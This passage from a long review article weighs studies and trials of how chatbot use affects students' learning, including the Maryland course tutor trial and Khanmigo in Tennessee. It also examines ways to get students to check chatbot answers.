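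If scores fall from 100 to 80 in the first group and stay at 100 in the second, the effect is −20. Six to ten months after students started using chatbots, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their scores on monthly exams, which they took without chatbots, had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after two years they were down by 24% for high school and 18% for university.

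A student who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot in the same month, and this method would count the whole decline as an effect of the chatbot. The researchers answer this well by pointing out that the two groups' scores were almost identical until one group started using chatbots, and that only five students who weren't using chatbots had a drop of more than 20% within six months. If students often lost interest so suddenly, many more non-users should have had such a drop, especially in 2022 and 2023, when few students used chatbots.

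The size of the effect is still hard to believe. The 20% drop equals 1.4 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 8th percentile. The researchers point out that the drop is close to the 17% loss in Turkey, but the Turkish loss was only 0.2 SD. Part of the discrepancy is because they averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students. Within single subjects, the effect would be about 0.7 SD. That is still more than three times the Turkish loss, though months of skipped homework could well do more harm than one practice session.

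About 81% of chatbot users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users, and the losses were concentrated in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that students who used chatbots for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used them for five hours or more lost 30%. These results fit the idea that chatbots do harm by replacing effort, but they don't prove it, because the students themselves decided how much effort to replace.

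*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly reports less study time and less learning on a commercial maths platform. It is also observational, and compares problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with ones they can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

### Why some trials found a gain and another a loss

The table puts the randomised trials side by side.

| Trial | Comparison group had | Effect on later test |
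|---|---|---|
| Turkish maths, plain chatbot | Books and notes | −0.2 SD |
| Turkish maths, hints | Books and notes | About 0 |
| Economics text in Berlin | The same text | +0.2 SD |
| New topic and essay at Middlebury | Web and library | +0.3 SD (+0.2 SD after a week) |
| Python, no copy and paste | The same course | +0.1 SD (not significant) |
| Python, copy and paste | The same course | +0.2 SD (not significant) |
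| Embedded systems, fifth task | Sources other than AI | +0.3 SD (not significant) |

Only the plain chatbot in Turkey lowered scores. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. But many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't describe what happens when students use ChatGPT.

The evidence is strongest for the difference between giving answers and giving hints. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards more active use of the same tool, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. In four of these, later scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, in which students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those using GPT Base.

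One of the two exceptions is *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), which found that students who pasted practice questions into a chatbot attempted more questions but did worse on the final exam. Giving students written guidance reduced pasting but didn't raise exam scores. Perhaps pasting is partly a sign that a student is already struggling or in a hurry, in which case stopping it won't help much by itself.

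Accuracy may matter too, but none of these trials varied it separately. The Turkish chatbot was wrong half the time, while the one in the Python experiments could solve every exercise. Only the Turkish chatbot lowered test scores, which might be due to its errors, the students' ages, or the difference between maths and programming.

The experiments also differed in what students gained from doing well in practice. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards grades, so students had a reason to get the right answer by any means. In the Berlin and Python experiments, students earned money only for tests they took alone. Students would plausibly copy more when practice counted, but this can't be the whole explanation, because at Middlebury a better essay earned more tickets in a prize draw and students with chatbots still learned more. A trial could test the effect of stakes by giving all students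 the same chatbot and grading the practice of only half of them.

The comparison group matters most in interpreting a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in a first-year physics course at Harvard. Strömberg and colleagues report that students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students work on problems during the lesson. The result is impressive because the comparison was demanding. But the tutor replaced a class instead of being added to private study, and Lehmann and colleagues note that it had safeguards against giving away solutions. The trial therefore shows that a well-designed tutor can beat a good class, but not whether Mara should use ChatGPT while doing her problem sheet.

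Studies disagree about how students' prior knowledge changes the effect of using a chatbot. In Berlin, the gains were mostly among students who had done worse on a first test. In the Python experiments, students who had done better gained about 2.5 more right answers from the chatbot than the others did. The Decoder reports that in China the top third of students lost 24% and the bottom third 16%. Researchers can't assign prior knowledge at random, and the Berlin and Python samples were small for such comparisons. In the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students who knew less did as well on the final test with the chatbot as without it. The researchers write that chatbots harm these students, but the apparent harm showed up only when they compared students who had finished the same number of exercises.

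## What happened when whole courses and schools were given chatbots

When a university adds a chatbot to its courses, many students never open it. In most trials of practice sessions and textbook chapters, students sat in a room with the tool in front of them and little else to do. In a real course, they also have lectures, deadlines, friends and ChatGPT. Trials of whole courses therefore measure the effect of giving students access to a chatbot rather than the effect of using it.

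### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built a course chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked researchers to test it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. It took place in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education.

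The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from materials that each instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then decided by lottery which of them would get the chatbot. The fifteen who got it also received setup instructions, how-to videos, suggested talking points and a weekly email showing how much their students were using the chatbot. The other fifteen taught as usual.

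Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with access to the AI tutor finished with grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. This is the cleanest comparison, because courses that are only similar may differ in difficulty. Across all courses, grades were 0.27 SD lower in the October working paper and 0.29 SD lower in a conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The 0.29 SD estimate has p < 0.10, which falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

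Students with access also participated less on the course website, where their recorded activity, including quizzes, assignment submissions and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. Liu and colleagues worry that the chatbot displaced work that students learn from, since asking it questions doesn't replace handing in an assignment. Some decline in website use would be harmless, such as when a student asks the chatbot for the exam date instead of opening the course page.

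The losses in final grades were more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as among other students. The researchers found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups.

Most students who used the chatbot treated it as a reference work. About 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, gives the total as 3,460 requests, so about 24 were for feedback.

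These categories don't measure how much thinking students did, but they show that students may use software mainly to look things up even when their university calls it a tutor.

### A loss too large for so little use

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had just one session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, calls this low use the paper's most important finding and complains that the abstract leaves it out. Bartanen praises the decision to run a randomised trial but describes many of the paper's main claims as "at best, unsupported and, at worst, just plain wrong".

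Chatbot use was heavily concentrated in one or two science and technology courses, mostly around exams, and most courses had almost none. Only two instructors ended the semester with the chatbot in tutor mode. Because so few students used the chatbot, Bartanen would expect no measurable effect on the average grade, whether the tool was good or bad.

Some arithmetic shows how serious this objection is. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, then the average effect on their grades was

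−0.37 ÷ 0.15 = −2.5 SD, approximately.

A loss of 2.5 SD would move a median student to the bottom 1% of the class. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Implied effect per user at 15% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade, same course | −0.37 SD | −2.5 SD |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 SD | −1.9 SD |
| Page views, same course | −0.37 SD | −2.5 SD |
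| Days active on the website, same course | −0.51 SD | −3.4 SD |
| Recorded participation, same course | −0.90 SD | −6.0 SD |

A study assistant could not plausibly have effects this large, especially on students who mostly opened it once or twice before an exam. But the 15% usage figure covers all students with access, and usage may have been higher in the sections of the same course. If half the students in those sections had used the chatbot, the implied losses would still be very large, at 0.74 SD in grades and 1.8 SD in participation. The result for all courses covers the same students as the 15%, so it avoids this uncertainty, and it still implies a loss of 1.9 SD.

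Either the chatbot somehow harmed students who never opened it, or the two groups of classes differed for some other reason. Even if the chatbot lowered its users' grades by 0.5 SD, the grades of students who never used it would have had to fall by about 0.35 SD to produce an average loss of 0.37 SD. A 0.5 SD loss would be more than twice the loss from the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial.

Liu and colleagues argue that the results must be interpreted in light of the wider AI environment at the university and in society. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT and similar products. According to L O L G O P, grades fell even among students who never used the assistant, and its presence may have made AI seem more expected or permissible. On this account, when an instructor adds an official chatbot to the course website, students take it as permission to use any chatbot, and some stop doing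 the work.

The Maryland students' homework scores don't fit well with the idea that they handed more of their homework to ChatGPT, though they may have done so. When students in Turkey and China used chatbots for their exercises, their scores on those exercises rose. If the Maryland students had done the same, their homework scores should have risen too, but the estimated effects were zero or negative. The results would fit better if students had felt free to skip the reading.

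Chance differences between instructors could also explain some of the loss. The trial had 2,379 students, but the lottery assigned only 30 instructors, and some instructors grade more strictly than others who teach the same course. If instructors' average grades varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, in the same units as the results, the averages of two groups of 15 would typically differ by about 0.15 SD by chance (0.4 × √(2/15)). A gap of 0.29 SD or more would appear about one time in twenty. The comparison within the same course uses fewer instructors, so chance could produce larger gaps there.

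Chance is less likely to explain a gap of 0.90 SD in participation. But recorded participation depends heavily on the instructor. If one instructor gives a weekly quiz online and another gives it in class, their students will have very different records, however hard they work. A few such instructors could shift the average a lot. Data on grades and online activities from the instructors' earlier semesters would help check this.

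The chatbot's incorrect answers probably explain little of the loss, since they mislead only students who read them. The paper's abstract does not include an error rate for the chatbot.

Provost Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, describes the results more cautiously than the abstract does. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she said in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). The university is still holding off on a wider rollout, which is reasonable even if the chatbot harmed nobody, because a tool that 85% of students ignore is of little use to them. The trial supports that decision much better than it supports the claim that course chatbots lower grades.

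### A marketing course where nothing changed

*AI Tutors in Higher Education* describes a similar trial in which a RAG tutor had no statistically significant effect on students' interest, self-efficacy, engagement or academic achievement. About 450 undergraduates took a course with or without the tutor for a semester, some in a classroom and others online in their own time. The researchers used surveys and tests before and after to measure the outcomes.

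*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a conference summary of what appears to be the same trial, identifies the course as introductory marketing. Students who used the tutor more often did no better than those who used it less. Classroom students and those without jobs used it more. Previous experience with generative AI made no significant difference.

A trial with 450 students in two equal groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 SD or more, so this one doesn't rule out a gain of 0.1 SD, which might be worth having if the tutor were cheap. The result makes a large loss like Maryland's look less typical. Neither summary includes a count of the tutor's errors, so it is unclear whether students received good answers that didn't help or a mixture of good and bad ones.

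### Two years of remedial maths in Tennessee

Schools can increase uptake by putting the tool into a lesson that pupils have to attend, which universities usually can't do. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested this in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended small remedial groups for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos.

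A chatbot called Khanmigo was available beside every exercise. It gave hints and asked questions but was set up not to supply answers. The other year groups, which served as the comparison, still had help through their usual sessions, which in most schools included some practice software without a chatbot.

Access raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year over the whole trial and 0.08 SD in the second year. Both results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, which only the second-year gain meets. Scores on the state's own test, which the researchers also planned to use, weren't yet available.

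Many pupils left the remedial groups when their maths improved, and Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. Suppose a programme helps ten pupils so much that they leave. A researcher who then compares only the pupils still attending has removed ten successes from one group and none from the other, and may conclude that the programme failed. Keeping everyone avoids this, but it dilutes the result, because some pupils in the average no longer receive the programme. In the second year, pupils attended for about 61% of the time the researchers followed them, so the estimate for a full year of participation is

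0.084 ÷ 0.61 = 0.14 SD, approximately.

This calculation also produced the 2.5 SD figure in Maryland, but its result here is believable because most pupils took part and the effect of access was small.

### How often pupils talked to the tutor

The gain doesn't show that the chatbot taught pupils much. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the chat records of 563 pupils with about 100,000 exercise sessions. Nearly all (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

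When pupils did write, they rarely explained their thinking.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", request for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The off-task messages included requests for jokes, raps and an essay about the history of pizza. The short answers are harder to interpret, because a pupil who replies "48" may be making as little effort as possible or may be responding as intended to a tutor that keeps asking questions.

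Khan Academy practice without a chatbot seems to produce similar gains. The researchers cite an earlier study that found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. The Tennessee programme produced about 0.008 SD per hour in its second year. Pupils practised for about 11 hours that year, so if they would otherwise have learned at the average rate, the chatbot could have added up to about 0.03 SD. Regular supervised sessions could explain the difference just as well. Pupils who mastered more skills also improved more, but after accounting for skills mastered, the researchers found no greater improvement among pupils who chatted more. Keen pupils may master more skills anyway, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the gain.

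In January 2026, Khan Academy made its chatbot, Khanmigo, more visible by replacing an icon that pupils had to click with a window that opened by itself, but there was no detectable change in how often they wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to join in throughout practice. One difficulty with Khanmigo is that pupils have to formulate a question, which is hard when they don't know what they have misunderstood.

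Students made little use of either Maryland's chatbot, which gave direct answers by default, or Khanmigo, which withheld them. University students who want direct answers may switch to ChatGPT if their course's chatbot doesn't provide them. Pupils in a supervised maths session can't switch so easily, but they can still guess again or move on. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to use such tutors, which seems right for this trial.

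The Khanmigo study did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong, so nobody knows how many of the 94,485 messages received a misleading reply. In a trial it cites, conducted in five British secondary schools, an AI wrote tutoring messages for pupils who had shown a misconception in maths, and an expert human tutor checked each message before sending it. Pupils in these sessions did at least as well as those tutored by humans alone, but a school using this method would still have to pay an expert to read every message.

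The Tennessee programme costs about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. A district that already staffs remedial sessions risks little by trying the software, even if most of the benefit comes from the exercises.

### Testing the tutor without changing the exercises

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chatbot adds to online maths practice, in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in one Tennessee district. In March 2026, the pupils spent a maths lesson on a practice website called NUMI. They all had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and the website also gave some of them, chosen at random, a chatbot that avoided direct answers. About a week later, everyone took a short test.

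The website also required some pupils, chosen at random, to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected this rule to give pupils a reason to use the chatbot properly. Copying one answer from the chatbot helps little, because the pupil still has to solve the next question.

Pupils with the chatbot worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question on the first exercise. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right, and they needed fewer attempts to answer correctly. Among pupils who had to answer three questions correctly in a row, those with the chatbot scored about 3 percentage points higher than those without it on the test question that matched the first exercise, a week later. The two groups scored about the same on the test question for a topic they hadn't practised.

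One would expect that pattern if the chatbot helped, because it shouldn't improve pupils' results on a topic they never discussed with it. But the gain was only marginally significant, and the researchers examined several combinations of exercise and rule, which makes it more likely that one would show a gain by chance. The rule alone produced no clear gain on the later test, although pupils under it answered more practice questions correctly.

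A gain of 3 points is small, but the comparison was demanding and the pupils had only one lesson. The gain was also about as large as the benefit of practising the topic at all. The paper's abstract gives no error rate for the chatbot, so it is unclear whether a more accurate chatbot would have helped more.

### Lessons led by teachers and tools that pupils open themselves

Setting aside time doesn't guarantee use. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Some children worked alone, and others had an adult with them to keep them engaged but not to teach them. Nearly half of the children working alone never used the platform, despite having sessions set aside for it, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the adults increased use but didn't raise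 achievement. Even doubling a few minutes a week would leave a child with very little practice.

The gains look larger where a teacher runs the lesson. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that using its Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks in Sierra Leone raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (SD), and that stronger pupils gained most. An earlier trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, cited by Oreopoulos and Low, found a gain of about 0.36 SD from a maths tutor that pupils used over WhatsApp in two school sessions a week.

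These gains are three or four times as large as the second-year effect in Tennessee. Teachers may account for some of the difference, since a pupil can't easily ignore a tool that the whole class is using. The comparison groups also differed, because most of the Tennessee schools already used other maths software in their remedial sessions. Research on older practice software has found the largest gains where the software replaced especially weak teaching. The same chatbot could therefore teach equally well in two schools but produce a large gain in one and almost none in the other, depending on what it replaced.

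Teachers also controlled the work in an Arizona school district, where 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins during 2025–26. The teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped pupils by text, speech or drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all.

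This is only a correlation, since the pupils who solved more problems may have been more motivated or had better organised teachers. The size of the difference also calls for caution. Two problems a week is a little over 50 in a school year. If each takes five minutes, that is about four hours of practice, and the gain per hour would be more than three times Tennessee's. Some pupils did far more than the minimum, so the true rate would be lower, but part of the difference probably reflects who the frequent users were.

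The usage figures are more informative. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, which Barshay compares with a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. But only 6% of the Arizona pupils met a more common standard of half an hour a week, so whether half the pupils used Goblins "regularly" depends on the standard. Barshay's account gives no figures on how often Goblins was wrong.

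Jing Liu of the University of Maryland worked on both this study and the university's own trial, and wanted them released together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. They don't show this quite so clearly, because the favourable study can't establish that the tutor caused the gain, and it is hard to see from the unfavourable one how its chatbot could have caused the loss.

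### What the reviews found

Few studies of AI in schools can show cause and effect. Stanford University's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 800 studies, from kindergarten to the end of high school, and only 20 of them produced causal results, according to L O L G O P. Many of the others presumably had different aims, such as describing what pupils do or what teachers think. The review came out in the spring, before the Tennessee and Maryland papers.

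According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, the Stanford review found that AI often improves pupils' performance while they are using it, but that evidence on how well they perform without it is limited and mixed. The review also found more promise in tools that guide pupils' reasoning and discourage copying than in general-purpose chatbots.

There are more trials with students of medicine, nursing and other health professions, and their results look more favourable. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 randomised trials of AI with 4,911 participants. Twelve of them, with 955 participants, tested how LLM-based learning aids affected theoretical knowledge. On average, students with these aids scored 0.53 SD higher than students taught in standard ways.

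The researchers rate the certainty of this result as very low. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, partly because teachers and students knew who was using AI. The trials were also small, averaging about 80 students, and their results differed far more than chance would explain. No trial in the review tested whether AI changed how students later treated patients. The outcomes all concern the students, so the review doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong.

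The average gain was 0.53 SD, but a nursing school that wants to know what to expect from its own students needs a prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in one new setting is likely to fall. The usual confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average across all settings. The table gives both for the LLM-based learning aids.

| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
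|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 7 | 0.93 | 0.40 to 1.46 | −0.40 to 2.26 |
| Confidence | 7 | 0.91 | 0.54 to 1.29 | 0.05 to 1.77 |
| Theoretical knowledge | 12 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.94 | −0.81 to 1.88 |

The two intervals are calculated as follows:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(SE² + τ²).

SE is the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, and t is a multiplier of about 2.2 for 12 trials. For knowledge, the confidence interval extends about 0.4 either side of the average, so SE is about 0.18. The prediction interval extends about 1.35 either side, so τ is about 0.58.

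More trials would shrink SE and so narrow the confidence interval, but they wouldn't reduce τ. If the effects really vary this much, a thousand trials could establish the average almost perfectly and still leave the nursing school unsure of its own result. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an average of 0.53 and a τ of 0.58 mean that students would learn less with the AI than without it in nearly one setting in five.

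The nursing school can narrow the range by focusing on trials that resemble its own plans. Results from a two-hour class where students must use a chatbot may be a poor guide to what happens when students can ignore it all semester. If a learning aid raises users' scores by 0.53 SD but only 15% of students open it, the average gain across all students with access is 0.53 × 0.15, or about 0.08 SD. A trial with 30 instructors would probably miss a gain that small, so the optimistic average for health students and the disappointing results from whole courses can both be right.

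## Ways to get students to check answers, and whether they work

Students miss many chatbot errors, often because they don't look for them. Developers can change how a chatbot presents its answers, and teachers can change the assignment or teach students how chatbots fail. To be useful, these measures need to help students tell right answers from wrong ones or get them to look answers up, since general suspicion isn't enough.

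### Showing how sure the chatbot is

Developers could counter confident errors by adding a sign of doubt, such as a "low confidence" label under an answer or an opening like "I'm not sure, but". This takes almost no effort from the student, but it helps only if the doubt appears mainly with wrong answers and students respond by checking.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays on 5,151 people in June 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes chatbots. Each person looked at a screenshot of one answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the right starting dose. The researchers added signs of high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

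People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. An arbitrary sign of confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. The experiment measured first impressions, not whether anyone would check the answer.

People also disagree about what such labels mean. The researchers interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

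Signs of doubt can also make students less likely to follow correct answers. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment where 40 high-school students answered questions with a social robot. Thirty students followed the robot's wrong answers to two easy questions, and only one followed neither.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar problem with displays at different levels of detail. Two of the three displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but with no clear difference between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites more encouraging research, in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. Judging whether that is an improvement also requires knowing whether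 they adopted fewer right answers.

### Warnings and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, though with 400 American adults recruited online rather than students. They answered two hard logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right about half the time.

Some people saw only the advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or without the final answer, so that they had to follow the argument. The table shows how often people followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. The last column gives d′, calculated from the other two. As with the French pupils, a d′ of zero means that people can't tell right advice from wrong.

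| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, but not in a second task, which was estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. It didn't significantly raise scores in either task. Leaving out the final answer also made people spend significantly longer on the advice.

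Highlighting made people rely less on wrong advice. It may also have made them follow correct advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Such a drop would matter more with an accurate chatbot. Suppose a student disagrees with a chatbot 100 times, and the chatbot is right in 80 of those cases. At the rates in the table, highlighting would help her avoid about 4 wrong answers but make her miss about 11 right ones.

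Highlighting also marks words that the model gave a low probability, which aren't necessarily part of a false claim. A model may split its probability between "swell" and "expand" when either word would do, and still give a high probability to a false date.

A reminder is easy to put under every answer, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. Their participants saw it for only a few minutes. However, they cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

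Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning with 252 school pupils using a maths tutoring program. Pupils who saw a message that the program's on-screen tutor might make mistakes sought more help. They may have been more careful, but asking the same program for another hint isn't the same as checking its answers.

### Answering first or opening the source first

A student who writes down her own answer before asking a chatbot has something to compare with its reply, but she may still accept a wrong one. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants who saw plain advice followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted the answers they had already given. Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing advice, so it doesn't show whether answering first helped.

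Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) did vary this step in an older classroom study, *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*. In early 2023, they tested several kinds of guidance with 145 students in a university database course, who did homework with a GPT-3 chatbot instructed not to give solutions. They randomly assigned some students to solve a problem before using the chatbot to refine their solution.

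These students averaged 56.9 out of 100 on the homework, against 61.4 for the others. On the final exam two weeks later, the averages were 56.0 and 55.0. The researchers treated the study as exploratory, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Solving first may have lowered homework scores somewhat without helping much on the exam, but the researchers didn't count how many chatbot errors students caught.

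Other students got a list of suggestions, examples of good conversations or an exercise in planning their first question. Kumar and colleagues then tried similar guidance with 356 adults solving maths problems online and found no significant differences in their scores.

When an answer depends on a cited paper, opening the paper is more useful than writing down a guess. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people who verified sources became better at judging when to rely on a chatbot, though these people still sometimes relied on it too much. They also cite research suggesting that people engage more with evidence that opens within the page than with links to other websites.

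A chatbot could hide its answer until the student had opened the source. Skipping the reading would be harder if the student also had to select the sentence that supports the claim, but this would take longer and annoy anyone who only wanted to look up a date.

### Making the check part of the assignment

A teacher can require students to find independent sources for, say, three claims in an essay. This is for students who know how to check but don't bother. Telling them to check may not be enough, since many of the chatbot-only students in the eye-tracking experiment had that instruction and still copied text directly.

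Students can find more errors when they are assigned to look for them. The power engineering students, who were assigned to examine ChatGPT's solution, found a much larger share of the errors than learners reported in the planted-error experiment. The two studies also differed in subject, errors and students, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of an assignment. A fairer test would give similar students the same faulty answers and require only half of the students to submit a check.

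The main drawback of requiring checks is the time they take. If each check takes a student two minutes, checking 20 claims takes 40 minutes. A teacher who spends five minutes reading each of 100 students' checks needs more than eight hours. Requiring checks only for the claims that matter most to the argument would take less time. Students could also have a chatbot write the checks, so a teacher might ask a few students to explain a source in person.

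### Lessons on how chatbots fail

Reading a short text about ChatGPT didn't make a group of Estonian pupils better judges of its answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with suggested solutions from GPT-4o. Half of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 randomly chosen pupils spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

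The pupils who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, a significant difference. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 for those who read the full text and 0.7 for the others. There were too few pupils to be sure that the text worsened their judgement, but it seems to have made them more suspicious of right answers.

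Pupils who rejected a wrong suggestion often didn't find the right answer, either. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 wrong suggestions and then solved the puzzle 22 times (32%). They would have got 25% right by picking at random from the four remaining options. Pupils who rejected a right suggestion could not solve the puzzle, because ChatGPT's answer was no longer among the options. This exaggerated the harm of rejecting a right suggestion, since in ordinary homework some of these pupils would have worked out the answer themselves.

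Puppart and Aru note that short texts had reduced reliance on wrong advice in earlier experiments with other AI systems. A longer lesson with practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how LLMs write and why they fail, then practised judging answers and improving their questions.

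Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended solved science problems with a chatbot. As in the earlier study with French pupils, some of the suggested questions left out essential information. When pupils used one of these, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their own final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others, a difference of about 0.3 SD.

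The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Everyone still had the chatbot during the test, so the scores measure how well pupils did with its help.

The workshop addressed vague answers more directly than false ones. A follow-up question can supply a detail the chatbot lacks, such as which plastics are on the worksheet, but if the chatbot has explained osmosis incorrectly, a follow-up may only produce a longer false explanation. Clerc and colleagues did not include checking against outside sources in the workshop or the measurements.

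### Children who built their own chatbots

In a study published in September 2026, Ozturk and colleagues had 115 American learners, aged about 8 to 18, build chatbots. A slider set how confident a chatbot sounded, and a separate bar showed how confident the model was in each answer. This could help children see that a developer can make any answer sound certain. The learners could also compare two models or have another model check a reply.

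In surveys, middle- and high-school students reported understanding hallucinations better after their programmes. Many younger learners still made their chatbots sound confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.7 in elementary school, 2.6 in middle school and 2.3 in high school. High-school students made their chatbots more open about their limits. The three groups attended different programmes, so age may not explain the differences.

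Middle-school students designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student, whose two chatbots included one of these, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". That standard is reasonable for a toy, but a student who applied it to a homework chatbot could assume its answers were right because it followed instructions.

Another student added a rule telling a chatbot to double-check its information, and thought it had helped a lot because the phrase "double check the information" appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But that phrase doesn't show that the chatbot consulted another source.

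The software may have encouraged this misunderstanding. It was designed to insert errors when another model rated a child's instructions as unclear or too vague, so children could see the errors disappear once they improved the instructions. An ordinary chatbot can still make mistakes when its instructions are clear. The researchers didn't test whether building chatbots made children better at catching errors.

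### Critical-thinking training at Bocconi University

General training in critical thinking might also help students question chatbots. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested such training with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. In November 2025, the students wrote short recommendations for getting alumni to notice and use the university's merchandise shop. The researchers randomly assigned 13 classes to have ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a training game in causal reasoning, both or neither.

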